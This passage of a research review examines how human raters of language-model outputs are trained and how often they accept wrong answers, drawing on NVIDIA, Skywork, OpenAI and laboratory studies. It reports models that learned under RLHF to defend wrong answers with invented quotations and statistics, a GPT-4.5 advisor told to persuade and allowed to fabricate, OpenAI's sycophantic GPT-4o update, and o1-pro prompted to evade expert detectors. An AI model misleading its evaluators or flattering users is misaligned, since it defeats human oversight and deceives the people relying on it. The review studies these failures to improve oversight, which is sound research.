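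NVIDIA gave its raters detailed written guidelines, which it also published. Raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then stated which they preferred and by how much. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use language models. NVIDIA told them to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has no ratings on these subjects, where OpenAI had asked its InstructGPT evaluators to be strictest about truth.

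The guidelines also explain how to weigh one error against another. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, which Spain won on July 14 in Berlin. One response says Spain won on July 13 in Munich, and the other says England won on July 14 in Berlin. The first has two mistakes and the second has one, but raters should prefer the first because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for. As with the InstructGPT guideline, following this rule can mean accepting false statements.

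NVIDIA told raters to lean slightly towards the shorter response in a tie. OpenAI's summarization raters had tended to prefer longer responses, a tendency this rule counteracts when responses are tied.

Raters had to write 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score and 10 to 50 words justifying each preference. If a rater chose a false answer but mentioned the error, the explanation shows that they noticed the error and accepted it, which InstructGPT's rankings could not show. Wang and colleagues searched the preference explanations for words about correctness, such as "accurate" and "incorrect", and found them in 49.4% of all explanations and 62.4% of those for scientific prompts. Raters therefore often gave correctness as a reason, though they may have been wrong about which response was correct.

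### High agreement after filtering

Raters of the NVIDIA data agreed closely, with a reported weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit the result to strict recruitment, the removal of poor raters, and filtering of the data.

The filtering makes the number hard to compare with others. NVIDIA kept only the three judgments on each item that agreed most with one another, and dropped the item if even these were far apart. For example, five raters might score a pair of responses 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, on a scale from −3 (strong preference for the first) to 3 (strong preference for the second). NVIDIA's method would keep the first three scores, record a preference of 2, and discard the scores of the two raters who preferred the first response.

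This probably removes careless work in most cases. But if the second response contained a well-hidden error that only those two raters had found, the filter would remove the people who were right. Agreement in the remaining data would rise, and so would the number of errors accepted. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

NVIDIA also found a difference that may come from training. Scale AI's raters often called one response clearly better, while Translated's raters more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might explicitly or implicitly train people to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's raters might have had easier prompts on which the models differed less. The two companies worked on different prompts, so the data can't show how much each explanation contributes. If training was the cause, it changed how firmly raters expressed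 their preferences, but not necessarily how accurate those preferences were.

The original HelpSteer project, in 2023, gave raters a training course and trial assignments, and admitted only those who passed. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues describe the entry requirements and guidelines in much more detail than any training.

### Raters who consult other models

NVIDIA banned language models from rating work, but Skywork AI used them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had in-house raters check comparisons taken from public datasets. Language models first labeled each comparison by task type and by how objective and controversial it was, then wrote a guideline for judging it. People who reviewed 500 of these guidelines rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average.

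Skywork's raters could use a search engine or a leading model such as GPT-4o or Claude. They had to search when checking facts and have a model run any code. The rules prohibited them from leaving the whole decision to a model, and they remained responsible for the final judgment. To save time, Skywork also had models mark many of the more objective responses as correct or incorrect before raters saw them.

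Liu and colleagues report the following agreement rates:

| Who labeled the data | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People and models together | 93% | 84% |

The combined method also selected new items similar to those on which the reward model had done badly, so giving raters an assistant was not the only source of the gain. Tools plausibly helped a good deal with facts and code. Liu and colleagues found that models were more efficient and reliable than people on mathematics and programming, where their raters were not always experts.

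This kind of assistance makes raters' experience harder to interpret. A rater who sees "correct" beside a response may look less carefully for mistakes and miss the ones the assisting model missed. Over time, the rater might learn the assisting model's weaknesses or come to trust it too much. Raters also received a new guideline with each item, in addition to the general rules, so they had less reason to memorize one company's standards. The researchers joined the rating in its later stages, and they do not report how long anyone else stayed.

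### Less disclosure over time

Most of the public record comes from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis graded the documents behind OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. He found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed much high-quality information in their early projects, and that they later disclosed far less or nothing. From GPT-4 onwards, he found no further information on how OpenAI chose or prepared its raters. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google cites its best practices for buying such work but doesn't describe any training.

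He suggests that the decline occurred because companies have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, may have little new to say about human ratings, and increasingly train on feedback from models instead. He doesn't rule out commercial secrecy. The procedures of 2022 may not describe how current raters are trained.

Publicly funded projects have been more open. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of Polish models that six research institutions built with government money. It has separate sections on how the team recruited and trained raters, which criteria the raters applied and how the team checked quality.

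OpenAI's closest thing to a newer rater guideline is the Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. In the first version, published in May 2024, OpenAI said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as guidelines for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from material it had used before. The stated plan does not show what raters have received since or how OpenAI trained them to apply the Model Spec.

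### The pipelines compared

In the table, "not reported" means the developer's published account does not give the information. The developer may still have trained or checked its raters in that way.

| Pipeline | Selection | Guideline | Practice with feedback | Ongoing calibration | Signs of tenure | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | Speed and agreement with researchers | Six qualities, with no fixed formula for weighing them | Yes, with researchers' choices and reasons | Shared items, office hours and video calls | Five busiest raters made over 5,000 comparisons each | 73% to 77% with researchers |
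| InstructGPT (2022) | Four-part screening | Excerpt published for final evaluations, but not for training data | Onboarding, with few details | Shared chat room and revised instructions | Not reported | 72.6% between raters |
| Anthropic (2022) | Spot-checks of conversations | "Helpful" and "harmful" left open, with warnings about invented facts | Not reported | Daily contact on Slack, no golden labels | About 30 regular raters, the busiest with perhaps 6,300 comparisons each | About 63% with researchers |
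| Llama 2 (2023) | Four tests, probably including preference raters | Not published for comparisons | Not reported | Not reported for comparisons | Not reported | No figure for the training data |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Feedback from quality checks | Not reported | Not reported |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Degree, work experience or fluency for specialist items | Published in detail | Not reported | Three to five raters per item, removal of poor raters | Not reported, but an average of about 19 to 32 judgments each | Weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering |
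| Skywork (2025) | In-house raters, criteria not reported | General rules and a model-written guideline for each item | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 81% and 76% for people alone, 93% and 84% with models |

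## What participants in laboratory studies are told

Companies have published how they chose and instructed raters, but have rarely reported how many wrong answers those raters accepted. Laboratory studies can measure this because researchers can pick tasks with known answers. Participants in these studies usually work for minutes or hours, and their preparation ranges from two sentences of advice to a trial that eliminated half the candidates.

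### The tasks and models in the 2024 experiment

The most detailed of these studies is a September 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues that tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. It used small, seven-billion-parameter models that are far weaker than current ones.

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) long. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided the right answers. The other task was to write short programs for problems from the APPS dataset. A program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

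The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate good arguments and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate good programs. They then applied reinforcement learning with three rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a model trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. The other came from a more general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the participants in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

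### A trial of ten items

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork for the reading task, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task they hired 20 people with Python experience, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering.

All participants began by judging ten outputs in the real interface and giving reasons. The researchers followed their progress, read what they wrote, and dropped ten of the 45 readers for very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with the model blindly. They dropped ten of the 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. Some had submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's, for example, and others had declared a program wrong after giving it badly formatted input.

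This trial was short, but it was more demanding than InstructGPT's entry test in one respect. Wen and colleagues compared readers' judgments with known right answers, whereas OpenAI compared candidates' rankings with its researchers' preferences.

Wen and colleagues used the trial more to select raters than to teach them. They do not report explaining mistakes to candidates or telling them which faults to expect. Anthropic, by contrast, had warned its raters about invented facts and statistics.

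In the main experiment, raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had to search for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

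### Raters accepted more wrong outputs

Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance.

| Task and reward | Rise in acceptance of all outputs | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF | Raters who made more errors on the later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
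| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Raters accepted more answers after RLHF, although correctness barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which is probably why the two reading rows start from different figures. On the reading task, a rater guessing at random would accept half of the wrong answers. These raters accepted slightly fewer than half before RLHF and clearly more than half after it.

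The last column compares each person's error rate on the two versions of the model, so it does not show that anyone's judgment declined with practice. The programming figure comes from only ten people, and the average increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the later version (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the earlier one), so the raters had not started putting in less effort.

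Part of the explanation is that the trained models made fewer of the errors raters usually look for. Many programmers began by scanning for code that would fail in an unusual case, such as an instruction to read past the end of a list. The original model often made this mistake, but the trained one rarely did. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. In one case its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. Raters quickly found the fault in the original model's program, but accepted the trained model's after it passed every test they wrote.

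Something similar happened with reading. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations containing many economic figures. A rater accepted the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics" showed it was correct.

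RLHF thus largely removed fragile code as a sign of error and made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so skill at spotting the old model's faults would have been less useful with the new model.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of an imitation of human judgment. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, had made the wrong outputs so convincing.

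### A dispute about the training setup

The flaws in those rewards may have been unusually severe. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for a machine-learning conference's blog track. They found that the language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during reinforcement learning. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the truncated text. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

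They then repeated the training for one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long text. The second argument is partly reasonable, since three minutes is too short to read the passage. But a hurried reader can still look up one quotation, and a reward model without the passage can't compare any of the answer with it.

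The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their findings do not invalidate it. Raters who had passed a trial accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers on the questions used for the comparison. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such a misleading model, and the critics think the reported effects are probably much too large.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether more or less capable raters would have been fooled as often, because all their readers were experienced and all their programmers knew Python. They also did not study tenure. The human study took 150 hours in total, an average of just over three hours for each of the 45 people who stayed.

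### One survey and three screening questions

Other researchers have prepared their participants much less. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, deliberately used time pressure to get unreliable human data. They were testing whether comparisons are better used to train the model directly or to replace weak human-written examples in its training data.

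Some online workers recruited through the platform CloudResearch Connect wrote answers to 15 requests, with one to two minutes for each and three easy questions mixed in to check their attention. Others had to pass three screening questions and then compared 50 pairs of answers, spending around 30 seconds and at most a minute on each pair.

The instructions asked the second group to mark on a scale "which of the answers you believe is more honest and helpful". Workers could keep a longer explanation of honesty and helpfulness open in another tab. The instructions banned outside sources, including Google and ChatGPT, and told workers to take the survey only once. The only warning that some of the statements would be false was in a disclaimer telling workers not to rely on the information or spread it.

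The screening questions were very easy. One asked where water that needs its salt removed probably comes from, and workers had to prefer the answer "a sea" to "a lake". Another asked how to compute the area of a circle with radius 5. Both answers gave the correct result, and workers had to prefer the one that also showed the working. That answer is more helpful, but the question tested a preference for fuller explanations rather than the ability to catch errors.

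Even so, the workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly good. Training on them gave results most like those of simulations in which the comparisons were reliable. Ye and colleagues conclude that ordinary requests remain fairly easy to judge even in a hurry. Brief preparation may therefore matter little when the better answer is obvious. The study did not measure a false positive rate, so its results cannot be compared directly with those from Wen and colleagues' harder tasks.

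*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used even simpler instructions. To test whether rewording a claim changes people's judgment of it, the researchers asked 120 workers on the platform Prolific to each judge 20 short claims as accurate or not. They told the workers to "rely on your existing knowledge and personal judgment" and not to look anything up.

### Judging flattery

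Sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily, are a natural test for inexperienced judges. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery, length, jargon or lists. They asked people which version was better.

For each of these features, the researchers recruited 300 fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, all with an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier work and a pass on the platform's test for AI tasks. In the introduction, the researchers told participants that the study was about evaluating text from AI models and would take three to four minutes. They also told them to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses" and give a detailed justification, and warned that they would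 not accept careless work. Participants then read a request and two answers, and chose one or declared a tie.

Each participant could judge at most three pairs per study. With 100 pairs and three judgments on each, 300 participants would have judged one pair each on average. They therefore saw too few pairs to learn how a model tends to respond.

These participants chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. They preferred the padded version in 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. People with a few minutes' instruction can evidently reject padding and jargon, at least when they see the same answer with and without them. The study does not show whether they would have caught a factual error.

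Participants who use a model themselves can react differently. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than the alternative, both when they imagined a conversation and when they had one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an "objective" version of an assistant an average trust score of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version also scored higher than the sycophantic versions on trust and satisfaction.

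One possible reason for the difference is that the workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study read flattery meant for somebody else. Anthropic's raters held their own conversations with the model, as users do.

### Judging a persuasive advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied deliberate persuasion. In the first of their four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and was allowed to make things up.

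Participants were told that they would talk to "an advisor", but not that the advisor was a language model or that it had an assigned position. The instructions said, "The advisor may not always be correct," and asked participants to "Think critically about the information that they provide." The consent form mentioned that the study would involve some deception.

The advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In some experiments, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They learned to discount bad advice, following a consistently wrong advisor 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two kinds of advisor as equally persuasive. A general warning to think critically did not have the same effect as seeing the correct answers.

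Even feedback had limited effects. In the first experiment, the rate at which the consistently wrong advisor changed people's minds fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations. On the final question, which the researchers had picked because the participant was unsure about it, the rate was 61%. These participants knew the advisor was unreliable, and on average rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7.

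What these participants learned may not help a rater much. Someone with an advisor that is always wrong can simply believe the opposite of what it says, but a rater usually judges a model that is right about many things and wrong about some, and has to work out which is which.

### What published studies usually report

These studies describe their participants' preparation unusually well. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. Only 52% included the guidelines or any introduction to the task, and 35% reported where the raters were recruited. Among papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three.

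Just 22% reported any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings. This category includes training, pilot studies and keeping only items on which all raters agreed, so the share that reported training must be smaller. Only 6% reported filtering out bad data afterwards, for example with attention checks.

These figures cover only what researchers reported. Some probably trained their raters without mentioning it, as Meta may have done with the people who compared its models' responses. The survey also covers human evaluation in general, and few of the papers set out to study how models mislead people. However, Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so the share of papers with adequate guidelines is probably below 52%.

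The researchers trained the three student assistants who read papers for them much more thoroughly. Over three weeks, the assistants coded ten papers, discussed their disagreements one to one with the lead researchers, and then coded five more. This training resembles OpenAI's onboarding for summarization raters more than it resembles anything in the experiments on persuasion and flattery.

### How laboratory and production raters differ

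Some laboratory participants were screened for skill or experience, while some companies' raters had little guidance or practice. Wen and colleagues gave programmers a trial that half of them failed, and the workers who judged flattery had good records and had passed a test for AI tasks. Some laboratory participants may also have rated for AI companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Wen and colleagues all recruited through Upwork. Anthropic largely left its raters to decide what "helpful" meant, and NVIDIA's raters judged only a few dozen items each on average.

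The clearer differences are in how much feedback people got, how much contact they had with researchers, and how long they worked on the project:

| Raters | Feedback on their judgments | Contact with researchers | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Not reported, apart from selection after ten items | Researchers read their reasons during the trial | About three hours each on average |
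| Ye and colleagues, comparisons | None reported after screening | Could comment at the end | 50 pairs, in at most 50 minutes |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | None reported | Could send messages through Prolific | About one pair per study |
| Jones and colleagues | Correct answers, in some experiments | Explanation at the end | Five short conversations |
| OpenAI summarization | Researchers' choices and reasons | Chat room, office hours and video calls | Perhaps 165 to 830 hours for the busiest |
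| Anthropic | Not reported for individual comparisons | Daily, for selected workers | Perhaps 6,300 comparisons each for the busiest |
| NVIDIA | Not reported | Through outside companies | About 19 to 32 judgments each on average |

The type of feedback differs as well as the amount. Jones and colleagues showed participants the correct answer, while OpenAI's summarization raters learned which summary the researchers preferred. The researchers' preference was probably a good guide to accuracy because summaries are easy to check, but on harder questions the researchers might have missed the same errors as the raters.

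The rules on checking facts vary too. Ye and colleagues banned outside sources, as did the study of reworded claims, whereas Anthropic asked its raters to check specific claims and Skywork required a search. A ban makes sense in an experiment on unaided judgment, but it may make people look easier to fool than they would be at work. The effect could be small, because Anthropic's researchers did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking.

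Production raters also usually compare two responses, while Wen and colleagues' raters judged one at a time. A wrong answer may be easier to notice next to a right one, but comparison doesn't help when both contain the same mistake.

Long experience on a project is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. Wen and colleagues' raters saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and had about three hours in all. They had little chance to learn the trained model's particular faults or get used to its style. A rater who spends months comparing successive versions of one model has time to do both.

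## The case that experienced raters learn to spot tells

The first view is that raters who judge a model's outputs for months learn to recognize its faults. They see far more outputs than laboratory participants do, some hear from researchers which judgments were wrong, and they talk to each other. If this makes them better at catching errors, laboratory studies overstate how easily a model's outputs mislead professional raters.

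Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model is wrong in 40% of the answers that contain an oddly exact statistic and in 20% of those that don't. A rater would have to find out whether roughly 40 answers of each kind were right before the difference could be distinguished from chance. If one answer in 20 contains such a statistic, the rater has to read about 800 answers to see 40 that do. Someone who judges 50 pairs in an online study would see about five. One of Anthropic's busiest raters, with perhaps 6,300 comparisons, would see about 630.

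But the rater also has to find out which answers were wrong. Otherwise they can learn that a feature is common, but not that it is a sign of a wrong answer. Most of the evidence on learning comes from studies of a related skill, recognising machine-written text, because researchers in those studies always know which texts a machine wrote.

### Five readers who could tell

Russell and colleagues gave readers 60 nonfiction articles at a time. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model had written the other half from the same headlines and subheadings. Readers did not see the headlines, which would have revealed the pairs. For each article, they decided whether a person or a machine had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them, and explained their decision in a paragraph.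 Nobody told them which articles they had got wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first test. Five people who often used language models for writing and editing caught 92.7% of them and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human articles. Four others, who did not use language models or used them only for other things, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 52.5%, which is close to chance. They were nearly as confident as the first group, with an average confidence rating of 4.03 compared with 4.39.

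The weaker readers gave bad reasons for their answers. They took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew which words models overuse. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the experts knew that the opposite is true. The weaker readers also attributed neutral prose to machines, which is a serious mistake with news articles.

The five experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations across all the tests, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. One expert noticed that invented people tended to have the same names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Another considered whether quotations sounded like speech. Because the experts relied on different clues, they seldom made the same mistakes, and their majority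 verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

This fits the idea that experience corrects raters' wrong beliefs about machine text. It also suggests that raters would benefit from sharing the tells they spot, since most of the experts had never noticed the names.

### How Russell and colleagues found the experts

Russell and colleagues, however, selected their experts by experience and test scores. One of the first five readers edited machine-written text every day and scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people who had a writing or editing background and often used language models. They gave each recruit five articles that at most two of the original readers had judged correctly. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, and the four who scored at least 90% on it joined the study as experts.

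Luck can't explain this. Someone guessing has about a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, so about two of the ten recruits might have passed the short trial that way, but getting 54 out of 60 by guessing is practically impossible. Still, six of the ten had the right background and were not selected. The 92.7% also comes from the articles the researchers used to choose the experts, although the later tests used new articles.

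Selection made sense for Russell and colleagues, who wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, but it means the study can't show that practice produced the skill. People with a good ear for prose may be more likely to become editors, and might have spotted machine text early on. Frequent use of language models was not enough by itself, since one of the four weaker readers used them daily, though not for writing.

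### Paraphrased and disguised articles

In the other four tests, Russell and colleagues changed the model or tried to hide the tells. The averages below come from the five experts' individual results.

| Machine articles | Average caught | Average false alarms | Lowest individual catch rate | Caught by majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
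| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |

For the paraphrased articles, GPT-4o reworded its own text sentence by sentence. This seems to have made the articles easier to detect. The experts mentioned typical machine vocabulary in 88% of their explanations, up from 69.8% for the ordinary GPT-4o articles. They also noticed that quotations always followed the same format, such as appearing at the end of every paragraph.

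To make the disguised articles, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used, combined the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model. They told the model to write articles that would get past a reader who knew the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught at least 86.7% of them. One new clue was that the model put "Dr." or "Prof." before people's names more often than journalists do. But the experts were less sure, and they gave 15.1% of their judgments the lowest confidence rating.

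The fifth expert caught 93.3% of the paraphrased articles, but then only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often. Nobody pointed out the mistake, so it carried over to the next set and got worse.

Another expert, who had used only ChatGPT and relied heavily on vocabulary, mistook none of the human articles for AI writing in the first test but 30% of them in the Claude test. Three of the other experts were also new to Claude, but each caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The skill therefore usually carried over to a new model, but a minority of readers did badly without realising it. This matters for production raters because the model they rate keeps changing.

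### What feedback adds

A randomised experiment can separate learning from selection. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same text. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups, one that learned after every pair which passage was which and one that got its results only at the end.

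The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. With feedback, the odds of a right answer also rose by about 5% with each trial, which compounds to 2.7 times the starting odds over the session's 20 trials, three of which were attention checks. The group without feedback did not measurably improve. Seventeen pairs are too few to rule out that people learn slowly from exposure alone, but feedback clearly made learning faster.

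Feedback seems to have worked by weakening wrong assumptions, much like those held by the weaker readers in Russell and colleagues' study. Participants found the machine's passage easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. Those who got feedback relied on this assumption less. Among those who didn't, a few were wrong very consistently, and the group did worst, scoring below chance, when it was most certain.

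Participants learned all this from the right answers, with no explanation of what to look for. Milička and colleagues contrast their experiment with *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), in which Clark and colleagues gave people brief training before the task. Some read instructions about which cues to trust, some saw labelled examples with explanations, and some compared a labelled pair of texts. All three groups improved, but the gain was statistically significant only for those who saw the examples with explanations. A company that wants raters to recognise tells may therefore do better with practice items than with a longer guideline. OpenAI's onboarding for summarization raters included such items, though the answers were the researchers' preferences.

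Milička and colleagues found that people who said they used language models often were no better at the task than people who rarely did, which counts against the simplest version of the view. What people use the models for may matter, since Russell and colleagues' experts edited prose for a living and the Czech survey asked only about frequency. The experts also judged whole articles, which offer more clues than the 100-word texts in the Czech study. Together, the two studies give more support to learning from feedback than to learning from exposure alone, though the Czech readers who got feedback were still wrong about a third of the time.

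### Judges who learned the signs of a wrong answer

A larger problem is that both studies tested tells about a text's origin. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy because it did not seem an important clue for their readers.

Experiments on debate come closer to testing the skill a rater needs. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had one debater argue for the right answer to a question about a short story and another argue for a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted from the story. In a second format, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single advisor, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and advisors were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

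Nineteen people took part, most of them university debaters or members of the research team, and the group changed somewhat over the seven months of the study. They learned the right answer after each session and met regularly to go over sessions that had gone wrong. Their discussions produced a list of advice for judges. One piece of advice was to watch for an error tell, arguments with few or irrelevant quotations, because GPT-4 was bad at putting a false spin on evidence. Judges could also ask for a summary of the whole story, since a model defending a wrong answer might give the right one away.

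Even with practice and feedback, the judges were hard to fool only when the advisor was bad at lying. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, they accepted it 13% of the time. They were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, which they rejected 26% of the time, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easier to recognize than an honest argument. When a skilled human advisor argued for the wrong answer, they accepted it 40% of the time.

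Michael and colleagues compare formats and do not trace how individual judges changed, which would be hard to do with their data. They added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, so many of the judges already had experience with debates between people when they first encountered GPT-4. Their low error rate with GPT-4 may be partly due to that experience, or may simply reflect how poorly GPT-4 argued.

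*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used one group of 21 judges for ten experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. The judges made 4,314 judgments, or about 200 each if all of them took part throughout. In debates between versions of GPT-4 where judges could not ask questions, they chose the right answer 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the experiment. The researchers kept changing the models, instructions and questions, so these figures don't form a learning curve. Despite two months of practice, the judges did worse in the last experiment than in any of the earlier GPT-4 debates, because weaker models were debating and made a poorer case for the right answer.

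The mistakes in these experiments also suggest a limit to what practice can do. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest advisor. In only 14%, they had gone along with an advisor who offered no plausible evidence. Practice can help judges avoid the second kind of mistake, but even experienced judges can't see a passage that the advisor has left out.

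A rater also has no opponent to supply the missing passage, and this can affect accuracy considerably. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a discussion with a single advisor.

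Some evidence suggests that noticing a trick helps people resist it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or faulty logic. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. Only 30% identified the right side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

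### The testers who thought GPT-4o was off

A failed update to GPT-4o also fits the view that experienced raters learn to spot tells. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025, and it made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

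These testers were experienced model designers who had spent a lot of time talking to the new version. Their judgment conflicted with the other evidence. The model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so ordinary users may have helped create a problem that the experienced testers could sense.

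The case is suggestive, but it is a weak test of whether experienced raters learn to spot tells. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. They were also in-house designers rather than paid raters. OpenAI wrote its account after something had gone wrong, and does not say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every release, their unease before this one would mean little.

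The episode does show how a company can lose what its experienced people know. A tester can tell colleagues that something feels off, but a rater who has to choose between two responses can express that unease only by choosing the other one, which may have the same fault. Unless the form asks for comments and someone reads them, the reward model will learn nothing from the rater's unease.

### Training against experienced raters

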